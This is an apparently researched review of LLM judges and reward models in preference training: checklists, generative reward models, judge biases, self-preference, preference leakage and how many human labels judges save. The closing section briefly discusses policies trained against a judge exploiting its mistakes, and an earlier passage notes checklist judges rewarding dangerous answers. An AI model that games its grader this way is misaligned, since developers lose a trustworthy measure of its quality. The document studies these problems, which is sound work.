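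A newer comparison, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), tests a reward model on answers more recent than its training data. The 9-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen 3.5, was trained on 20,160 votes from a website where people ask two anonymous models to build the same web application, such as a game, and pick the better result. It was then tested on 6,858 later votes about applications from more advanced models. If outdated training data were a serious problem over this period, an off-the-shelf judge should have done better.

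The reward model matched 70.8% of the votes (the paper's introduction gives 70.2%), and the best off-the-shelf judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 69.1%. Training on 20,000 examples of the right kind therefore gave slightly better predictions than the judge's general knowledge, even though the examples were old. This is a milder test than reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy toward answers that exploit the reward model. Chi and colleagues also chose their judges for low cost, and a stronger judge might have matched the reward model.

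The information given to the judge mattered more. Gemini matched 65.6% of the votes when it had only the code of each application, and 69.1% when it also had a record of another model using the application, with up to 30 actions such as clicking and typing. The same kind of record improved the reward model by about two points. Chi and colleagues recommend a reward model when there is enough data from the same domain, because it can be more accurate and cheaper to run. They recommend an off-the-shelf judge when a developer lacks the data or computing power to train a reward model.

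### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric reward grades an answer against written criteria and combines the grades into one number. Some rubrics apply the same criteria, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, to every prompt. A checklist is a rubric written for one prompt.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes how to write checklists automatically. Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer a prompt, with varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail as yes/no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

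The same large model then gives each answer a grade from 0 to 100 on each question. It does this 25 times, and the training program averages the results. Where a short program can check a requirement exactly, its verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the program averages this with the judge's grade. If $s_j$ is the resulting grade on question $j$ and $w_j$ is that question's importance, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

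The checklist for a request to write a sentence with the word "dense" had two questions, whether the word appeared (importance 100) and whether the sentence was coherent and grammatical (importance 75). An answer that scores 100 on the first and 60 on the second gets a reward of 82.9.

Splitting the judgement into a checklist can stop a judge from missing obvious failures. One prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 both to a good translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also gave the jumble 0, but it underrated two good sentences containing "dense", giving them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6.

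The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The checklist method did best on IFEval and InFoBench, which test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The table gives results for the other three tests. FollowBench measures how often an answer meets every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on ordinary requests, with Arena-Hard corrected here for style and AlpacaEval for length.

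| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is too broad for these results. Checklists beat both reward models on all three tests of explicit requirements, the kind a checklist contains. On the two tests of ordinary requests, Skywork beat checklists on both and ArmoRM beat them on one. But checklists were the only method that improved the starting model on every test, which makes them the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask for.

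The wording of the criteria matters too. When the researchers asked a model to turn each prompt into a checklist without showing it any answers, the trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3 and did slightly worse than the starting model on IFEval. Lee and colleagues found that more detailed criteria raised a judge's agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% but made almost no difference on helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt for summaries lowered agreement to 69.8%. A developer can read and edit a judge's criteria in minutes, but has to compare the new verdicts with people's to find out what the edit did.

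Criteria taken from the user's request can also leave out things the user didn't ask for. A checklist for a dangerous request would probably reward an answer that fulfills it. On the safety questions in the original RewardBench, the checklist judge was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training.

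### Reasons that people can check

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a judge's reasons reveal its mistake. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names the dolphin and the shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, picks the longer list as more comprehensive and detailed. Its explanation does not take into account that the user asked for two. A scalar reward model with the same fault would have produced only a higher number for the longer list.

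Specific verdicts can also help a model correct its work. Chi and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Luna repair faults in computer games, checking its own repairs over five attempts. It fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could test the game by playing it, and 55.4% when it could only read the code. A stronger model, not a person, counted the successful repairs. A single score for the whole game wouldn't have identified which requirement was still broken.

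Writing out reasons doesn't always make a judge agree more with the preferences it should match. It raised agreement with the UltraFeedback dataset's labels from 52% to 68% for Mahan and colleagues' small judge, and agreement on summaries by one or two points for Lee and colleagues' large judge. But in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, agreement fell from 76.7% to 73.5% when the judge, Qwen 3 235B, reasoned before grading.

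This fall happened because the judge became overconfident in its grades. It graded each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged the possible grades, weighted by probability, as Lee and colleagues did. In 88% of pairs, the judge's reasoning led it to put all the probability on a single grade for every criterion on both answers. The averages became whole numbers again, and 11.3% of pairs tied.

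Every tie counts as a failure in the agreement figures, however. If coin flips had decided the ties, the judge with reasoning would have matched about 79% of the labels, more than it did without reasoning. Reasoning therefore made the grades coarser, but the experiment doesn't show that it made the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The researchers turned reasoning off, so the judge that labelled their data gave no reasons that anyone could check.

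### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Mahan and colleagues tested whether a judge's general knowledge helps with unfamiliar prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as an off-the-shelf judge and trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and several generative reward models from the same base model.

During training, the best generative model reasoned about each pair of answers many times and gave a verdict each time. DPO then trained it to favour the reasoning that led to the recorded preference over the reasoning that didn't. Training the model only to imitate the successful reasoning hardly improved its agreement with the recorded preferences.

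In one experiment, the training data were comparisons of math, code and logic solutions from the UltraInteract dataset. The familiar test used new pairs from that dataset, and the unfamiliar one used the reasoning questions in RewardBench.

| Model | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf judge | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Generative reward model with reasoning | 90.2% | 87.2% |

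The Bradley–Terry model did very well on pairs from a familiar dataset but worse than guessing on another dataset with similar subjects. This is the critics' best evidence that a scalar reward model can fit the data without learning what makes an answer good. The off-the-shelf judge was much less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on the familiar pairs, but its accuracy didn't collapse on the other dataset.

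Reasoning seems to explain much of the generative model's advantage. Another generative model, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, got only 70.8% of the unfamiliar pairs right. The source of the reasoning also matters. Mahan and colleagues trained a model on explanations that another model had written after seeing the correct verdict. The trained model matched the best generative model on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench.

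The differences were smaller when the training data covered ordinary requests. After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley–Terry model and the best generative models matched the preferences in 73–74% of its new pairs, compared with 68% for the off-the-shelf judge. On RewardBench, the generative model with reasoning scored 81.9%, while the best of the other trained models scored 78.9%, about the same as the judge's 77.8%. How much trouble a reward model has with unfamiliar prompts therefore depends a lot on how narrow its training data are. Mahan and colleagues used 61,000 general comparisons, compared with 26 million for Skywork's later models.

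### Benchmark accuracy and the policies that result

On benchmarks that test both, recent scalar reward models are at least competitive with much larger off-the-shelf judges. The table shows the closest comparisons. The RewardBench 2 scores for Gemini and Skywork come from Malik and colleagues, and the Qwen score comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

| Test | Off-the-shelf judge | Scalar reward model |
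|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 79.5%; Qwen 3 235B: 74.4% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B: 84.1% |
| Votes on web applications | Gemini 3 Flash: 69.1% | Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B: 70.8% |
| New UltraFeedback pairs | Llama 3.1 8B: 67.8% | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B: 73–74% |

Stronger judges have come out since Malik and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, so the order on RewardBench 2 may have changed.

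Skywork scored about ten points higher than the Qwen judge on RewardBench 2, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's. The paper doesn't explain why or give figures for the drop, so it's hard to tell whether the reward model misjudged the answers or was a poor fit for this procedure. One of the tests of the policies, AlpacaEval 2, also uses a language model as its judge, so it may favour policies trained on another language model's judgments.

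The project still used reward models. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a set of small networks attached to another Skywork reward model predicted how good each answer was and how uncertain the prediction was. The program used these predictions to choose two answers for the judge, whose grades served as the labels.

With the same judge and prompts, the average gain over the starting model on four tests ranged from 1.6 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on how the program chose the pairs of answers for the judge to compare. The best methods paired a very good answer with a much worse one. The judge-free method behind Olmo 3's preference data, which always labels a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's, gained 13.7 points. That method's labels were much less useful for training reward models, where even random pairs graded by the judge did far better. But for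 DPO on common kinds of request, the choice between a judge and a reward model may matter less than having pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

### The cost of each judgement

Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries with GPT-4 as the judge cost 6 cents at 2023 prices, including a second comparison with the summaries in the opposite order. They estimated that human labels would cost more than ten times as much.

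A judge takes more compute than a scalar reward model, which reads each answer only once. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* needed eight calls for each pair because it graded two answers on four criteria. Without reasoning, it judged about 12,000 pairs an hour, so the UltraFeedback dataset of roughly 61,000 pairs would take about five hours. Reasoning slowed it to about 800 pairs an hour, or more than three days for the dataset. Mahan and colleagues had their generative models judge each pair 32 times and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points over a single judgement.

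Checklists take even more compute. Grading the answers took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or about 20 seconds of GPU time per pair, while the DPO training that followed took about three hours. Cutting the number of grades per question from 25 to 3 reduced the grading time to 32 hours. This worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

A developer who labels a fixed dataset has to run the judge over it only once. In direct RLAIF, the judge has to grade every answer the policy writes during training, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest judge for this reason. On summaries, that judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest one. Training a reward model on the large judge's labels lets a developer use the better judge without running it throughout training, so removing the reward model can mean settling for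 a worse judge.

### The judge's own preference training

The strongest objection is that many instruction-tuned judges have already been fitted to preference data, the step that critics of reward models want to remove. Companies usually train chat models on such data before release, often with a reward model. Mahan and colleagues note that Meta used separate reward models to train the Llama 3 family, which includes the off-the-shelf judge they used. If those reward models overrated long answers, Llama may have learned both to write long answers and to rate them highly. The fitting would then have happened earlier, at another company, on comparisons that the developer using the judge has never seen.

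A judge can be useful without having learned from a reward model. Google had instruction-tuned the PaLM 2 models that Lee and colleagues used as judges but hadn't trained them with reinforcement learning, and one of them still produced win rates of 74% and 66% in direct RLAIF. However, that was a small model tested on two tasks, and instruction tuning itself influences a judge's taste because it teaches the model to imitate answers that somebody considered good. Most developers today would also choose a judge that has had preference training.

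A better reply is that developers usually build reward models from instruction-tuned language models too. A reward model therefore inherits whatever the original model learned from preferences, and developers then fit it to preferences again. An off-the-shelf judge skips this second fitting. Mahan and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring the second fitting's effect, since their judge and their Bradley–Terry model both started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The second fitting raised accuracy on familiar reasoning problems from 69% to about 94%, but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 77% to below 50%.

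The reply doesn't show how much distortion remains from the first fitting. To measure that, researchers could use one language model as a judge before and after its preference training, and compare both sets of verdicts with people's on pairs of responses that differ only in, say, length. If the later version favoured length more than people do and the earlier one didn't, the preference training would have caused the distortion. A developer can run this test only if the company has released both versions. Someone who fits their own reward model can at least inspect the comparisons used in the last step of its training.

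## Biases of LLM judges and whose standards they apply

An off-the-shelf judge avoids the accidental patterns in a developer's preference data but may have biases from its own training. To find them, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and count how often the verdict changes.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found this in judges from two model families even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that came from repetition alone. For example, if a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when the answers swap places and 4% when the prompt is repeated, the excess is 8 points. They call the excess a bias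 only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. They tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Order of presentation

Position bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The five 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so this well-known problem has largely disappeared from capable recent models.

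Position bias persists in small, cheap judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two answers had more of a given quality, such as clarity. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, chose the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer came second. GPT-4o-mini leaned the other way in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), favouring the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

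The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair of responses in both orders and average the results, or record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and removes only the effect of order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference labels in JudgeBench, a test set for judges. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right only 60–69% of the time. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, its first verdict was right 47–51% of the time. That figure has to be close to half because a judge that reverses its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

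The way a developer reads the verdict can also make position bias look worse than it is. A quick method is to compare the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply, but some judges don't start with a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, collected 924 pairs on which this happened. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 89.7% of those pairs when they read it from the first token, and on 47.5% when they let the judge finish its reply. In most conditions, measured accuracy differed little between the two methods, so the quick method mainly distorts bias audits.

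### Length and style

Anyone testing a judge for length bias has to consider which answer gets the extra words. The usual test pads the worse answer and checks whether the judge switches to it. A judge that penalizes padding passes easily, even if it would also reject a good answer for being too long.

Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well, and this misled all five of the 2026 judges. These judges apparently punish padding, whereas researchers had found that earlier judges rewarded it. Punishing it is less clearly a mistake, because both answers in these pairs reach the correct result and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. Padding could remove that advantage, in which case the judge is right to change its verdict.

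Settling this would require people to judge the padded answers themselves. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, which found that LLM judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did.

In the best-known study of style, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a baseline model's. They changed the judge's instructions to ask for an overall preference and a separate one on each of completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They then measured how closely scores on each criterion correlated with the overall score across models. The table gives the average correlation for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

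| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations are between scores for whole models, and the same judge gave every score. If a judge's overall impression affects its separate grades, the correlation for style will be too high.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem by directly altering all of the best-scoring model's answers, in one way at a time. When they changed one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", the model's score fell by 13%. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone without changing the facts, the score fell by 96%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered the score by 63%.

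This is strong evidence that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalised an unpleasant tone far more than a factual error. People might do the same, especially if they didn't notice the error. Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. People's votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 and 0.65 with HELM and LiveBench, two benchmarks with known right answers. The judge's scores on Arena-Hard correlated with them at only 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that people's preferences track correctness imperfectly, and the judge's even less closely.

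They then built a larger test, SOS-Bench, from 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, safety and instruction following, and found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with these measures. All of these results come from judges that are now two years old, so the effect sizes are out of date. The method is still useful, because a developer can make the same alterations and test a new judge in an afternoon.

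Developers can tell a judge to ignore length, as Lukassen and colleagues did, but the judges in their study still reacted to padding. Developers can also correct win rates statistically, as AlpacaEval 2 does for length, although a correction can also remove credit for useful detail. Asking for a separate verdict on each criterion doesn't help much if the developer then uses the judge's overall verdict, which followed style in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

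### Preference for its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) ran a simple test for this on ten judges, comparing the scores each gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher on average, GPT-5.5 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points. Grok 4.3 and one of two Qwen models scored their own answers significantly lower. The differences for the other five could be due to chance.

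These raw gaps don't show bias, because Kimi's answers may have been better. The same work reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

Other researchers look only at cases in which the judge's answer was worse than the alternative, so that preferring it must be a mistake. But a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a right answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model. The judge's self-preference is then

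$$P(\text{picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's inferior answer})$$

where the alternative is the same better answer in both cases. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time. After subtracting the control, only 6.8 points were left, so most of its mistakes had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. For Gemma 2 9B, however, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

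Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies this way and found that a judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they relied on other language models to decide which answer was better for open-ended questions.

The obvious remedy for the self-preference that remains is a judge from a different developer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that rewriting all the answers in one style reduces it, which suggests that judges partly respond to a familiar style. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that having the judge reason first helps. Detailed criteria may not remove the problem either, since Pombal and colleagues, cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), found that judges favoured models from their own family even when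 grading against a rubric.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

Their leakage score measures how much better each student does with the judge it learned from. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each judge that their own student wins 60% of comparisons with the other's student. Each student then wins 60% with its own judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. The leakage score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%. The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of judges.

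The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data. In the middle rows of the table, that source was a model trained on the judge's answers.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
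| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on how the student was trained. Imitating the large model's answers produced the 23.6%, while running DPO on the large model's verdicts produced only 5.2%. A developer who uses a judge only to label pairs therefore risks less leakage than one who also trains on the judge's answers.

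The leakage score shows that two judges each favour their own students more than the other judge does, but not which judge is closer to people's preferences. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human labels on pairs that included answers from GPT-4's students. GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers have a detectable style. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In the test with human labels, changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the 17.8 points to 7.3. All these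 remedies require the developer to suspect a relationship between judge and student, and Li and colleagues note that most companies don't disclose what they trained their models on.

### Contradictory verdicts

A judge can contradict itself even if it has none of these biases. Suppose it gives answers A and B a grade of 4 and answer C a grade of 3. When it compares them in pairs, it rates A and B equal, rates B and C equal, and prefers A to C. Rating B and C equal contradicts the grades, which put B above C. The comparisons also contradict one another, because if A equals B and B equals C, A should equal C.

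Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *TrustJudge*, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Score-comparison inconsistency, their term for a clash between grades and comparisons, affected 23.3% of pairs when the judge graded from 1 to 5. Pairwise transitivity inconsistency, their term for a clash among the comparisons, affected 15.2% of small sets of answers. These clashes include cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but most cases involved ties instead.

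Coarse grades cause many of the clashes, because two answers of different quality can both get a 4. TrustJudge uses a 100-point scale instead and averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns it. For comparisons, it adds up each outcome's probabilities from both orders of the answers and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a 55% chance of being better and B 35%, but when B comes first, it gives A 40% and B 55%. The written verdicts conflict, so the ordinary method would record a tie. TrustJudge would pick A, because A's total is 95 and B's is 90.

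These changes reduced the two rates to 14.9% and 4.4%. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a method that produces fewer ties leaves fewer for other verdicts to contradict. A tie may also just mean that the judge can't see a difference. Someone could find A and B too close to call, and B and C too close to call, yet still see that A is better than C. But agreement with human-verified verdicts also rose by 1 to 7 points, depending on the judge, so the method did more than make the verdicts consistent with each other.

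### How these biases compare with a reward model's

A scalar reward model can't have position bias, because it reads one answer at a time. Its comparisons can't contradict each other either, because they come from its scores. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study because five of their nine basic tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label, for example by adding a note that 90% of people prefer answer B. Judges that compare pairs introduce these faults, and a developer can avoid many of them by asking the judge to grade each answer separately.

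Consistency doesn't make a reward model more faithful, however. One that scores only length will never contradict itself.

An answer's length and style affect both reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is easier to correct in one respect, because its developer can add comparisons in which the plain answer wins and retrain it. Developers who rent a judge from another company can change only the prompt and how they process its verdicts. But swapping the order of the answers or averaging the grades requires no new human labels.

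Writing out a verdict may also protect a judge against some biases. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which read both answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Most are language models that a company fine-tuned for this purpose. They were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges but more biased, and all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

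### Seeing a quality and weighing it

Removing all these biases wouldn't make a judge's standards match people's. Two unbiased judges can still disagree about whether a short answer is better than a thorough one.

Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, distinguish two possible sources of such disagreement. Judges may see different qualities in the answers (perception) or give the same qualities different weight (prioritization). The researchers gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge said which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy.

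On one request for a home workout, 8 judges preferred answer A and 11 preferred B. All 19 agreed that B was more specific, and all 18 that judged insightfulness consistently found A more insightful. Across the whole collection, when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attributes they could both decide.

That figure overstates how similar the judges' perceptions are. It counts an attribute only if each judge gave the same answer whichever order the responses appeared in, which happened about 22% of the time when the judges chose different winners. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness.

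To estimate the weights, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute judgements:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ is 1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge can't consistently say. Each $w$ is the attribute's weight, and $b$ is a constant. In one pair from the collection, both answers explain why a second batch of pancakes browns faster, but A is more concise and B explains more. If a judge's weights were 0.2 for conciseness and 1.0 for explanation, and nothing else mattered, it would choose A 31% of the time. With weights of 0.9 and 0.4, it would choose A 62% of the time, even though it saw the same differences between the answers.

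The judges weighted criteria differently. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while its successor, Gemma 4 31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Wordier answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so no fixed set of weights would suit both.

### Fitting a judge to people's preferences

A developer can keep a judge's attribute judgements unchanged and fit new weights to a dataset's own labels. Cao and colleagues did this separately for each dataset. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. People supplied the labels in only nine of the 17 datasets, and AI models or benchmark designers supplied them in the rest.

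They also compared reweighting with fine-tuning four of the judges on the same labels. The table gives agreement with the reference labels, using either 256 labelled pairs per dataset or all 35,156 pairs.

| Judge | No fitting | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Reweighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
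| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With few labels, reweighting did better than fine-tuning every time, probably because it has only 87 weights to learn for each dataset. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges. Reweighting with all 87 attributes takes a lot of compute, since the judge compares each pair 174 times, once in each order for every attribute. But using only the six most important attributes kept most of the gain.

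When Cao and colleagues listed the same six attributes in the prompt as a rubric, agreement rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.8 points when they fitted weights to the attributes. A rubric lists the criteria but leaves their weighting to the judge.

A judge fine-tuned on human preferences shares most of the properties that critics object to in reward models. It learns from the same clicks, including the careless ones, and it can go out of date. If it learns from pooled comparisons, it also merges the preferences of people who disagree. Even the reweighted judge uses the same sigmoid and the same kind of labels as a Bradley–Terry reward model. ArmoRM, which developers use as an ordinary reward model, already combines scores for separate qualities in a similar way, using weights that depend on the prompt.

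Reweighting still has two advantages. The developer can read the weights and see, for instance, that empathy counts for more than correctness. And because the attribute judgements stay fixed, a few thousand noisy labels can change how much clarity or accuracy counts, but not what the judge rates as clear or accurate.

Fine-tuning a judge on another model's verdicts avoids careless human ratings, but the judge then learns that model's standards. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained its judge on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. The fine-tuning also introduced a bias towards particular prompt formats, which the researchers had to correct separately.

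### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer who doesn't fit the judge to people's preferences still needs human labels to find out how closely it matches them. Even a judge with high agreement can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers to grade two better models. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and the other gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, and it accepts the answers that both it and the model get wrong. The first model therefore scores 95 and the second 90, although they actually got 85 and 90 right.

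*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when the models are right in every case where the judge is right. It then examines how much a judge can help if the developer corrects for its errors. In the standard method, the judge marks a large number of answers and people mark a small random sample of them. The developer estimates the judge's bias from the difference between the two sets of marks on the sample, then subtracts that estimate from the judge's overall result.

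The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's marks and people's. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label becomes worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the human sample is random and the marks are simply right or wrong. They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can then save at most half the human labels.

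The saving in human labels is often smaller. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, and the judge correctly grades 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.33. Combining 1,000 human labels with the judge's labels then gives about the same precision as 1,490 human labels alone.

When two chatbots are evenly matched, each wins half the comparisons. The judge is usually right more often than that, so the limit of one half doesn't apply, but the formula still does. If a judge agrees with people 72% of the time and errs equally in both directions, it makes a thousand human labels worth about 1,240. It would have to agree about 85% of the time to double their value. In experiments on a knowledge test and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half the human labels only when a strong judge graded a much weaker model.

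These results apply to measuring a model's quality with any imperfect grader, including a reward model or poorly instructed crowdworkers. They don't limit how useful a judge's labels are for training, where the aim is a better policy and an unbiased estimate isn't necessary.

Developers could save more human labels if they already knew something about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval into the estimate, though those rates may change when a new model writes different kinds of answers. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, developers might need as little as a quarter of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues also make an exception for tasks with abundant data for training a specialised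 evaluator, where developers already fit reward models.

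## What happens when a policy is trained against an LLM judge

Most tests of LLM judges use a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy's answers keep shifting toward whatever gets higher grades, so training can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's. The critics' case for judges therefore depends on what happens to a policy trained against one for a long time.

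*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tests what happens when a policy is trained against an LLM judge. It compares judges that grade immediately with judges that reason in writing first.

### Training the judges and the policies

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a large reward model as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues instead used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded answers from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely they followed the instruction, and then on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to reproduce these grades, using about 164,000 graded examples.

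The non-reasoning judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the grade. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its grades. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accuracy:

$$r(s,\hat{s}) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

Here $s$ is the gold judge's grade and $\hat{s}$ is the trained judge's. A grade that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns 0. This second stage mostly fixed formatting problems. It cut the share of the judges' replies that were malformed, such as ones that repeated endlessly, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

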